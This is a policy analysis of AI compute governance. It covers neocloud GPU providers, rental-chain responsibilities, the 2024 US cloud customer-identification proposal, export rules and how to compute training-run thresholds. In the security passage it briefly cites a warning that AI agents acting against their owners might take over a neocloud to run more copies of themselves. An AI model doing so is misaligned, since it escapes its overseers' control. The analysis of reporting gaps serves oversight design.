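A provider's measured size also depends heavily on the date. In its November 2025 results call, CoreWeave (2025) reported about 590 megawatts, and by the end of December it had 44% more. Its fleet then doubled in the first nine months of 2026, and it expects to pass 1.85 gigawatts by the end of the year. At 945 H100e per megawatt, that would be 1.75 million H100e, or about 3.3% of the 53 million projected earlier for the whole world. The newer chips do more work per watt, so CoreWeave's share has probably not changed much, though its fleet has more than doubled.

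### What kinds of company these are

The largest neoclouds sell most of their capacity to a few big customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to ABI Research. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026). Nebius has large contracts with Microsoft and Meta. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius expects to deliver more than half of Microsoft's contracted capacity by the end of the year. The rest will come in 2027 because of a power problem at its New Jersey site. Such a company's customers are easy to identify, though some of them rent the capacity onward.

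Former bitcoin miners entered the business with experience running power-hungry hardware. CoreWeave started as a cryptocurrency miner in 2017 and became a cloud company in 2020. SemiAnalysis, in a passage reposted as *NeoCloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, describes a $9.7 billion deal between IREN and Microsoft for part of IREN's 750-megawatt site in Childress, Texas. Some miners instead supply capacity to other providers. Core42 gets its 70 megawatts in Buffalo through TeraWulf, another former miner. Synergy lists both companies as neoclouds, so adding up the capacity of every company on its list could count the Buffalo site twice.

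The regional clouds include many telecoms companies, and some have chips far from home. Core42 has small sites in San Jose and Grenoble as well as its Buffalo capacity, but nobody outside the United Arab Emirates can rent its GPUs there. In April 2026, Nanos and colleagues began to track companies including Tatra Supercompute in Slovakia, SK Telecom in Korea and BytePlus, a division of ByteDance. This part of the market is still small by revenue. ABI Research attributes 88% of neoclouds' GPU-rental revenue in 2026 to North America and expects that share to fall to 72% by 2030.

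Small regional providers can still be a serious security concern. When SemiAnalysis tested FPT Smart Cloud, a Vietnamese provider, misconfigured network keys let the testers see every other customer on the network. They found the same fault at Ori, which had chips in London and Dallas. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's warning that AI agents acting against their owners' wishes might try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

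Inference companies run finished models for customers, often on rented chips. A cost model by Nanos, Shan and Cheang helps explain why this work spreads so easily to small providers. They compared a highly rated neocloud with a lower-rated one whose machines fail more often and take longer to repair.

For a training run on a cluster of about 5,000 chips, they estimated that failures would add 21% to the cost at the lower-rated provider and 6% at the better one. The gap is partly due to their assumption that the customer uses better recovery software at the better provider. Every chip in a training run works on the same job, so one broken server can stop all of them. A company serving a finished model can send the request to another server, so the extra failures add only about 0.5% to its costs.

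Inference companies can use spare chips from lower-tier providers all over the world. Large training runs are more likely to stay with the better providers, although a developer who wanted to avoid oversight might accept the extra cost of using a lower-tier one.

GPU marketplaces are the hardest to count. SemiAnalysis rates Vast.ai as a single provider. A regulator could reach the platform with one rule, but would have to find each owner of the machines individually. Such scattered machines are unlikely to host the largest training runs.

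The last group is companies from other industries. SpaceX had 3% of the world's cloud-infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy data reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. That put it sixth, just ahead of CoreWeave with 2%. Akamai, best known for delivering websites and video, had around 1% and recently signed an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes the capacity as being for CPU workloads, meaning work on general-purpose processors. Akamai also rents out GPUs, but the contract doesn't indicate how many it has.

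### Why neocloud revenue tripled while the hyperscalers' share of chips rose

Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue at $9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, 223% more than a year earlier, and at over $25 billion for the full year. Despite this growth, the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

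Part of the answer is that everyone was growing. An increase of 223% means revenue was 3.2 times the previous year's. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a neocloud had to triple its chips just to keep its share. If prices were steady, the neoclouds' share as a group may have barely grown. The hyperscalers could have gained share from other owners, such as Chinese companies or businesses that buy their own chips.

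Synergy's 2025 neocloud revenue also includes OpenAI's chatbot subscriptions, and CoreWeave's results suggest that these were a large part of the total. CoreWeave had revenue of $1.37 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds combined, and revenue roughly follows size, the 16 companies together earned less than $2.8 billion that quarter. Synergy's total had already passed $5 billion the quarter before. OpenAI probably accounts for much of the difference, and most of the chips it used belonged to Microsoft and Oracle. Growth in its subscriptions therefore raised neocloud revenue, while the extra chips were counted under the hyperscalers.

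Synergy's 2026 release describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a distinct category, so it is less clear what the $25 billion includes. That figure is close to the $23 billion Synergy had forecast for a total that included OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI is still included.

Hyperscalers are also among the neoclouds' largest customers. When Microsoft needs more compute than it has, it can buy chips and rent from CoreWeave in the same quarter, which raises both its own chip holdings and CoreWeave's revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the rented chips as CoreWeave's. Including the chips that hyperscalers rent from neoclouds would raise the hyperscalers' share above 71%. Meta earns no rent from the chips it uses for its own products.

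Revenue can also change with prices, even when the number of chips stays the same. CoreWeave's revenue rose 42% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its active power grew only about 13%, from 1.5 gigawatts (as reported by The Energy Mag) to just over 1.7. Some of the extra revenue came from sites that opened during the second quarter and brought in revenue for all of the third. But CoreWeave's management also said that prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Even its older chips cost customers 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter.

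Revenue rankings can still help a regulator notice new companies. Nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers by mid-2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). But CoreWeave and the software company Salesforce have equal shares of 2% in the same kind of ranking, so the regulator would have to ask each company about its chips.

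These companies may not last, even with fast-growing revenue. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, about four times its operating income. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about neoclouds' debts, and Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas to expect consolidation. A merger or bankruptcy would remove a name from the list, but the chips would usually keep running under a new owner. For example, the investment company Brookfield has bought Ori, and its cloud business is now called Radiant.

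## Deciding which company in a rental chain must comply

A regulator with a complete list of providers would still have to decide which of them must comply, because several companies can be involved in renting out a single chip. A landlord supplies the building and the power. Another company may own the chips, and a third, the operator, may keep them running. A cloud company may then sell the computing service under its own name, and a reseller may sell it again. The tenant, at the end of the chain, is the customer whose software runs on the chip.

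In Childress, Texas, for example, the former bitcoin miner IREN supplies computing capacity to Microsoft. IREN is the landlord, the owner of the chips and their operator. Microsoft can use the capacity for its own products or sell it to its cloud customers. If one of those customers is a reseller, a developer could train a model at Childress without a contract with either IREN or Microsoft.

Other chains divide the roles differently. In Buffalo, TeraWulf supplies the site, while Core42 has the machines and runs the computing service. Heim and colleagues wanted to regulate the legal entity that owns and operates data centers. At Childress that is clearly IREN, but in Buffalo a rule with that wording would need to specify which of the two companies it binds.

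### What each company can know and do

| Role | Company at Childress | What it can know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | IREN | Who leases the space and how much power they draw | Cut the power or end the lease |
| Chip owner | IREN | Who leases or runs the chips | Take the chips back if the lease allows it |
| Operator | IREN | Its direct customer, and how heavily each machine is working | Disconnect particular machines |
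| Service seller | Microsoft | Each account holder, how they pay and how many chip-hours they use | Refuse or suspend one account |
| Reseller | A company reselling Microsoft's service | The tenant's identity and what it bought | Refuse or drop the tenant |
| Tenant | The reseller's customer | What the work is for | Stop the work |

A landlord usually knows only the company that leases the space. It can use the power meter to estimate the maximum number of chips running. A hall drawing 14 megawatts, for example, can be running no more than about 10,000 H100s at full power. The landlord can cut that power, but doing so would stop every customer's work in the hall, so it makes sense only as a last resort.

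The owner of the chips may know even less. An investment company can buy chips and lease them to an operator without being able to log in to them, so it would know little beyond who pays the lease.

An operator can see much more of what the machines are doing, but it may not know who is using them. Suppose a court ordered IREN to cut off a developer that rents through Microsoft. IREN could disconnect any machine at Childress, but if it rents whole machines to Microsoft, only Microsoft could tell it which ones the developer was using.

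The company that sells the service is usually best placed to comply, because it has the customer's account details, bills for the chip-hours and can suspend one account without affecting the others. When customers rent through a reseller, the cloud company can't link their use of the chips to their identities. If a reseller rents 10,000 chips, for example, the cloud company sees one large customer, though the chips might be going to 40 small firms with 250 each.

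Conversely, a developer could rent 2,500 chips through each of four resellers, all of which buy from the same cloud company. If the law required a report on any customer with more than 5,000 chips, no reseller would have to file one, although the developer had 10,000. The cloud company could add up the four accounts only if the resellers told it who their customers were. It might still notice if the developer tried to use all the chips for one training run, because the machines would need fast connections between accounts, which the cloud company would probably have to set up.

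Only the tenant can be sure what the work is for. According to Heim and colleagues, an operator can probably tell that a large training run is under way, but not what goes into it. A reseller can ask its customer about the purpose but may have no way to check the answer against what the machines are doing. Checking a declared purpose therefore takes information from both ends of the chain.

### Hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds

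When a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud, the number of companies a regulator must reach depends on the duty it wants to impose. For customer identification, the regulator may need to bind only Microsoft, as long as the rule covers all the compute Microsoft sells, including compute it rents from IREN, CoreWeave, Nebius or Nscale. A rule that applied only to chips Microsoft owns would miss the rented ones, even though Microsoft holds the customer records.

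The difference could be a few percentage points of coverage. If Microsoft's 62% share of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue also applied to CoreWeave's 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025,

0.62 × 0.85 million ≈ 0.53 million H100e

0.53 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 2.6% of the world total

This would raise the five hyperscalers' coverage from 71% to about 74% without adding a company to the list. The estimate is only illustrative, because the revenue share is a year older than the chip count and Microsoft may use some of the chips itself. Nscale's planned 200,000 Blackwell chips for Microsoft would add roughly 500,000 H100e.

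Making Microsoft comply would do less for security. Microsoft can write security terms into its contracts, but the neocloud's staff control the building and much of the network. For example, a reseller's identity checks would not have fixed the network fault at FPT Smart Cloud. A regulator that wants to protect model weights has to make the neocloud comply as well.

Meta's deal with Nebius is simpler as long as Meta uses the chips for its own work. Meta is then the tenant, and Nebius knows who its tenant is. But Nebius would be the service seller for anyone else who rents the deal's spare capacity. A blanket exemption for neoclouds that supply hyperscalers would leave those customers unchecked.

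### The 2024 US proposal on customer identification

The US government tried to assign these duties in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US providers of IaaS would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI models those customers trained. The original concern was foreign hackers who rented US servers, sometimes through foreign resellers that might not track who their customers were, and moved to new servers before investigators could catch up.

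The Bureau defined a US IaaS provider as any US person that offered an IaaS product. US persons included companies organised under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. An IaaS product was a service that provided processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers could run software they chose. The service could provide a whole machine or a share of one, and free trials counted.

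This definition covers much more than AI. The Bureau expected it to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users. A company that offers only a ready-made AI model would probably fall outside the definition, because its customers can't install their own software.

At Childress, Microsoft would count as a provider, and so would IREN if the company that signed the contract is organised or located in the United States. A landlord that supplied only space and power would not, because it offers no computing. In the Bureau's example, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building, and that US company has to report the training.

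#### Checking foreign customers

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time. The provider could verify the customer's identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

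The checks also covered beneficial owners, meaning individuals who have substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. Otherwise, a foreign developer could set up a US company and rent chips through it as an American customer. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" when a customer or owner claimed to be a US person.

A provider that couldn't verify someone's identity would need rules for when to refuse the account, when to allow restricted use while it kept trying, and when to close the account. It would keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The Secretary of Commerce could also order US providers to refuse or restrict accounts for foreign persons who used US services for malicious cyber activity or had a pattern of selling those services for such use.

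#### Reaching resellers at home and abroad

The Bureau treated US resellers as providers, so they would have to identify their own customers even if they owned no machines. A company that was only a reseller could, by agreement, adopt its supplier's identification program instead of writing its own.

For foreign resellers, the Bureau put the duty on the US supplier. Microsoft, for example, would have to make sure any foreign reseller of its service had a written program that met US standards. It would collect information from each reseller, certify the programs to the Bureau every year, and hand over a copy within ten days if asked. If Microsoft knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

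This approach spares the US government from having to regulate a foreign reseller directly. The US supplier can cut the reseller off, and could face penalties for continuing to deal with one that had no program. But the supplier would mostly check the reseller's procedures. The proposal didn't require it to verify each of the reseller's customers again.

The text is less clear about longer chains. In one passage the Bureau described a foreign reseller as having an account with a US provider, but in the formal definition it mentioned only an IaaS account. A second foreign reseller that bought from the first might therefore count under the formal definition but not under the other passage, and the US provider might not know that the second reseller existed.

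#### Reporting large training runs

Providers would also have to report a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The Bureau didn't set a compute figure in the proposal. It planned to publish the technical conditions separately so that it could update them as AI improved.

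A provider would have to file its report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the model of AI chip. It would also describe how the model weights were protected and list any serious security incidents in the previous four years. Foreign resellers would send the same information to their US supplier, which would pass it to the Bureau.

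The duty to report depended on "knowledge", which included being aware that something was highly probable. A company couldn't escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts, but it could honestly be unaware of some of them. An operator may recognise that 10,000 chips are training one model without knowing that the customer is foreign, while a reseller may know the customer is foreign without seeing how the chips are being used. Unless the two companies share this information, neither may realise that a report is due.

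The Bureau also considered arrangements other than ordinary rentals. A US company that invested in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train a covered model. A job that didn't meet the technical conditions at first would become reportable if changes during training caused it to meet them.

#### No exemption for small providers

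The Bureau considered excluding small companies but decided against it, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. A provider could adapt its program to its size and risks, but the rule applied no matter how few chips, customers or employees the provider had.

Providers of any size could ask for an exemption if they had a good enough system for detecting and stopping abuse. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting other departments and could withdraw the exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

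The lack of a size cutoff made it hard to estimate how many companies the rule would bind. The Bureau's low estimate was 25 US providers, assuming that none of them sold through US resellers. Its high estimate added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, for a total of 1,837. The Bureau acknowledged that most of these resellers probably don't resell computing, but it had no better count. Its estimate of total compliance costs ranged from about $271,000 to $171.7 million. It couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only their US suppliers have that information.

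Duties on resellers could therefore affect the number of regulated companies far more than the choice between five and seven large owners. The Bureau's figures aren't directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's count of 209 GPU providers, because the Bureau counted only US companies and included services unrelated to AI.

#### What happened to the proposal

The proposal does not appear to have become law. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted or finalized in a copy from March 2025. A later vendor article, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, mentions export conditions that the Bureau finalized by January 2026 but still describes the customer-identification rule as forthcoming. Neither source is recent enough to confirm the rule's status in December 2026, so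 a provider should check the official record.

If the Bureau finishes the rule, the reseller and training provisions may be the hardest to keep. They came from Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The basic duty to identify foreign customers came from an earlier order issued on 19 January 2021.

### Rules that start with the chip's owner or exporter

In January 2025 the same Bureau chose a different company, the owner of the chips, to apply for a trusted data center authorization (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). A company with this authorization could receive AI chips without applying for a licence each time. The authorization was part of a framework for exporting AI chips that also limited the quantities that could go to many countries.

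The owner is a natural choice for an export rule, because the government wants to know who will receive the goods. But the requirements also covered cybersecurity, supply-chain security and staff, and the owner might control only some of these. The Bureau recognised that one company might own the building, another guard it, another own the machines, and others protect the data or use the compute.

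An owner that couldn't certify everything itself had to name the other companies involved, and the Bureau could then require the owner to obtain written assurances from them. This partly solves the problem with passive owners, because an investment company would have to identify the operator that controls its machines. But the rule doesn't give the owner a way to see the tenants, and a written assurance is only as reliable as the company that signs it.

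The Commerce Department never enforced the framework, so it never got a real test. The Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, and completed the rescission in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register, places the duty one step earlier in the chain, on the exporter. To qualify for case-by-case review of a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200, the exporter must vouch for the recipient's customer checks. It must also list any remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

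The exporter can refuse the sale before it ships the chips, but afterwards it has much less influence and normally can't see who logs in. A customer list in a licence application can also go out of date as the recipient finds new customers, so the recipient's own checks on its customers matter more over time.

The November 2026 rule on remote access covers more companies. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all investigate their customers. The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips within a country needs a licence if it knows they will serve a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement can also apply when a data center later changes how it uses its chips, even if the company holding them had no part in the original sale.

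### Chains where nobody checks, or everyone relies on someone else

A regulator can test a draft rule by following real rental chains from the building to the tenant. For each duty, it should ask which company would be penalized if nobody did the work. If no company would be, the rule has a gap. If two would be, the regulator should ask each of them who does the work, because each may name the other.

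The 2024 proposal has examples of both problems. The table applies its text to several chains, each ending with a foreign developer.

| Chain | Who would verify the developer? | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company rents directly to the developer | The cloud company | None in the chain itself |
| US neocloud supplies a US hyperscaler, which rents to the developer | The hyperscaler, and possibly the neocloud | Unclear overlap |
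| US cloud company sells through a US reseller | The reseller | Each may rely on the other |
| US cloud company sells through a foreign reseller | The reseller, under its supplier's supervision | The supplier may see only paperwork |
| US landlord houses a foreign company's chips | Unclear, possibly nobody | The landlord sells no computing |
| Foreign subsidiary of a US company rents out its own chips abroad | Nobody | The subsidiary is not a US provider |

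The Bureau deliberately excluded foreign subsidiaries after several companies and groups that commented on an earlier version argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. A US parent that operated abroad through a branch would be covered, while one that set up a separate foreign company with its own chips would not. If the parent owned the chips and the subsidiary only resold access, the subsidiary might count as a foreign reseller.

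In the landlord case, any gap is more accidental. A foreign company might put its chips in a US building and rent them out from abroad. The landlord supplies only space and power, so it isn't an IaaS provider. The foreign company has a lease but no IaaS account with a US supplier, so it doesn't fit the definition of a foreign reseller. The rule would reach the company only if having machines in the country made it a person "located in the United States", and the proposal didn't explain whether that was enough. For a site like Core42's in Buffalo, the answer could depend on which legal entity signs the customers' contracts.

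At Childress, IREN and Microsoft might both have to identify the same foreign customers. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau wrote that providers wouldn't have to verify US customers unless those customers resold part of their account to a foreign person. That could make IREN responsible for identifying Microsoft's foreign customers, even though it can't see who they are. But under the text of the rule, IREN could stop once it had verified that Microsoft and its beneficial owners were US persons. Microsoft would have to identify its foreign customers under either reading.

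The option to borrow a supplier's program creates another risk. A US reseller that adopted Microsoft's program would still be legally required to carry it out, but its staff might assume that Microsoft's systems verify the customer. Microsoft might see that the reseller is American and not check who is renting from it. Neither company would then have checked the developer's identity, even though both had the same well-written procedures.

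A better rule would let companies share the work but make one company responsible for each task. The company with the tenant's contract should verify identity, because it deals with the tenant directly. It should also give its supplier a customer identifier that stays the same across resellers, so the supplier can add up the four orders of 2,500 chips in the earlier example. The operator should secure the machines and provide usage figures for each group of them. The service seller should suspend accounts, with the operator as a backup if the seller refuses or disappears. A landlord probably needs no routine duty beyond naming the company that runs the machines.

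This division reduces privacy and commercial secrecy. Resellers may not want to give their customer lists to a supplier that also competes with them. An identifier held by the regulator or an independent body could reduce that problem, because the supplier would learn that two orders came from the same customer without learning the customer's name.

The regulator also has to decide how many of these companies to supervise directly. If it supervises every seller, it can hold a careless reseller responsible, but it may have to find and inspect hundreds of small firms. It could instead supervise only the large suppliers and make them answer for their resellers, as the Bureau proposed for foreign resellers. That would leave far fewer companies to supervise, but the regulator would depend on those suppliers to investigate, and sometimes drop, companies that bring them business.

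## Working out a size cutoff from the activity to be caught

Once a regulator knows which company in a rental chain should comply, it has to decide how large that company, or its customer, must be before the rule applies. It is better to base the cutoff on the number of chips needed for the activity that worries the regulator, such as a very large training run. A round number such as 10,000 chips is easy to write into a rule but harder to defend than one calculated this way.

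### The calculation

chips needed = C / (T × p × u)

Here C is the size of the training run in FLOP, T is the time available in seconds, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u is the share of that peak the chip achieves. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Heim and Egan assumed that u was 40%.

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on H100s. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and an H100's 16-bit peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, so

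10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 32,500 chips

The cutoff changes a lot with the assumptions. The table varies one assumption at a time and uses Epoch AI's chip speeds. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, and the table relies on the same ratios holding at 16 bits.

| Assumption changed | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None (H100s, 90 days, 40% of peak) | 32,500 |
| 30 days | 97,500 |
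| 60 days | 48,700 |
| 120 days | 24,400 |
| 180 days | 16,200 |
| 30% of peak | 43,300 |
| 50% of peak | 26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, a Blackwell chip | 12,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 49,500 |

The 60-day row agrees with Heim and Egan's published estimate that such a run would need at least 48,000 H100s. A developer could in principle halve any of these counts by training entirely with 8-bit numbers.

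Time is the hardest input to choose, because the developer controls it. With 20,000 H100s instead of 32,500, the same run takes 146 days. According to a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months, so 90 days is at the short end. A regulator that wanted to cover a four-month run would have to lower its cutoff to about 24,000 H100s.

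Running the same job more slowly on fewer chips doesn't change the number of chip-hours it uses. The base case uses 32,500 chips for 2,160 hours, or about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $350 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed. A cutoff on total use is therefore harder to avoid by slowing down than a cutoff on the number of chips.

### What the cutoff can attach to

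A regulator can use the same 10^26 FLOP to set a limit on a customer, a machine, a building or a company. The table uses 32,500 H100e as the cutoff in every row except the last.

| Cutoff attaches to | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's use | Anthropic's use of Amazon's Indiana campus, about 470,000 H100e | SpaceXAI training on SpaceX's own chips, unless internal use counts |
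| One cluster | Mistral's 13,800 Blackwell chips, about 35,000 H100e, if they form one cluster | The 20,000 H100s Oracle rented to xAI |
| One site | Core42's 70 megawatts in Buffalo, enough for about 49,000 H100s | An operator with 20,000 H100s in each of two cities |
| A company's whole fleet | CoreWeave, however it divides its chips among buildings | Voltage Park's 24,000 Hopper chips, which could finish the run in 122 days |
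| Cloud revenue | CoreWeave, with $3.66 billion in one quarter | SpaceX's Colossus sites before SpaceX had a customer for them |

Some of these cutoffs would also cover companies the regulator has little reason to reach. A cutoff based on a site's electrical power would include ordinary data centers. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, only a minority of which had AI chips. A cutoff based on fleet size would cover Tesla, which uses all its chips itself. That may be reasonable for a security duty, but Tesla would have no cloud customers to identify.

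Revenue is the easiest of the five to check, because companies already report it, but it is the least closely related to training. A provider that raised its prices, as CoreWeave did in 2026, could cross a revenue cutoff without installing more chips.

For customer identification, the natural cutoff is on the customer's use. But a regulator also needs to know which operators to supervise, so it needs a second cutoff on fleet size, which it can derive from the first. An operator with fewer than 24,400 H100e can't host a 10^26 run in four months even if it gives one customer every chip, so a regulator could leave it out and still cover every such run that fits inside one company.

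This would exclude most small providers. The 125 unrated providers on SemiAnalysis's list had at most about 600,000 H100e between them, so no more than 24 could have had fleets that large, and probably far fewer did.

### The case for a threshold on use

In October 2023, Egan and Heim made the best-known argument for a cutoff on customer use. They wanted it set at about the compute used for the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, so that it covered those models and anything larger.

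An operator could apply such a line using only its billing records, by converting each customer's chip-hours into the most FLOP the customer could have used. The line would also affect very few customers. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a company that can spend that much can handle some paperwork. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would be either far below the line or far above it.

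The operator would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity check would lose access. In the base case above, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72 of a 90-day run, but the operator would usually know about such a run much sooner. In 2023, renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, according to Heim and Egan.

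A customer's total use includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim noted that the total could be two to four times the compute in the final run, so a customer that has used 10^26 FLOP may have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This error would lead a regulator to check more identities than necessary rather than to miss large runs.

The larger problem is that a running total with no end date eventually catches almost everyone. A company that keeps 8,000 H100s busy for a year passes 70 million chip-hours, even if it never trains anything and only uses a finished model to answer users' questions. The rule needs to count use within a limited window, such as any 120 days.

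Even with a window, the gap between small and large customers may be narrower than Egan and Heim expected. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute. A company with a popular product can use as much compute as a frontier developer. Heim and Egan suggested telling the two apart by their network traffic. A training cluster mostly communicates within itself, while a cluster serving users sends a steady stream of small replies to many addresses and gets quieter at night.

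### Whether the customer's identity matters more

Interconnected, a technology newsletter, objected to compute thresholds in 2023, shortly before the Biden administration adopted one. It argued that if the aim is to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries, the customer's identity is what matters. An American regulator would want to know if a terrorist group or a blacklisted Chinese company such as SenseTime ran even a tiny job on an American company's chips. The newsletter proposed that cloud companies constantly check their customers against government blacklists and automatically report unknown customers that suddenly start using AI chips.

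Heim and Egan, by contrast, wanted to bar companies on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, from renting compute above the threshold but not below it, because a few rented chips would give a Chinese company nothing it couldn't already get at home. For rentals below the threshold, they wanted cloud companies to report every six months how much compute each region was renting. A sudden rise in small Chinese orders, for example, could mean that a developer was splitting up a large project.

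The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. Sanctions usually prohibit any dealings with a company, so a threshold makes little sense there. Oversight of frontier models concerns everyone who trains one, including American companies that aren't on any blacklist, so regulators can't use a list of names to find them. Blacklisted companies already rent through subsidiaries and shell companies, as Interconnected acknowledged. Checking a name against a list does little good unless someone has first verified who is behind it.

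In their original paper, Egan and Heim suggested combining light identity checks for all cloud customers with thorough checks above the threshold. This compromise seems better than either pure version. But every provider would have to carry out the light checks, including the hundreds of small ones that a fleet cutoff would exempt.

### Why a fixed number ages

#### Faster chips

A cutoff stated in speed covers smaller and smaller fleets as chips improve. An operator with 13,000 H100s is well below a cutoff of 32,500 H100e. If it replaces them one for one with GB200s, it has about 33,000 H100e and is over the cutoff.

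A cutoff stated in chips or megawatts has the opposite problem, because it becomes looser as chips improve. Under a limit of 32,500 chips, an operator could run 30,000 GB200s and finish a 10^26 run in 39 days. By Epoch AI's figures for power per installed chip, the 90-day run takes about 47 megawatts of computing equipment on H100s but only 27 on GB200s, so a 40-megawatt limit written with H100s in mind would miss the newer cluster.

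Speed is still the better unit, because its errors add companies to the list rather than missing large runs. But a regulator that never raised the cutoff would eventually supervise many firms of no special importance. A fleet of 32,500 H100e was about 0.16% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the total reaches 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, the same fleet will be 0.06%.

#### More efficient training

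A line stated in FLOP has a more serious problem, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a regulator that wants to keep catching the same capability after t years has to lower its line to

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for g. The table applies that range to the 10^26 line and shows how many H100s would reach the lowered line in 90 days.

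| Yearly efficiency gain | Line after one year | H100s needed | Line after two years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,800 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 3,250 | 10^24 | 325 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 540 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

These rates would require very different rules. At 3 times a year, a regulator could keep up by revising the cutoff annually and adding some mid-sized neoclouds. At 10 times, the regulator could no longer use the total compute of the 125 smallest providers to rule any of them out after a year, because any one of them could have 3,250 H100e. At 60 times, the rule would soon have to cover a single server rack.

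The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, measured how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach a given score fell, then averaged the results using weights it chose by judgment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made similar direct comparisons and found a median of about 10 times a year, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also allows for 10 times a year or more, and says that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold.

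The highest figures for small developers may be overstated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements up to 2023, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helped large training runs much more than small ones. Changes of this kind accounted for close to 90% of the efficiency gains the paper could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer with nine H100s may not benefit from an improvement that only helps training runs on thousands of them.

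Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this at small scale. They combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained with up to 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 line. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little less than 2 times a year. It would be risky to rely on such a low rate for frontier models, because the tests were small and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But the result makes the nine-chip scenario hard to believe.

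A regulator could reasonably plan for a factor of 3 to 10 a year and check whether small models are catching up faster than that. If they ever caught up completely, no cutoff would help. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card and governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

#### What OpenAI's 2026 data adds

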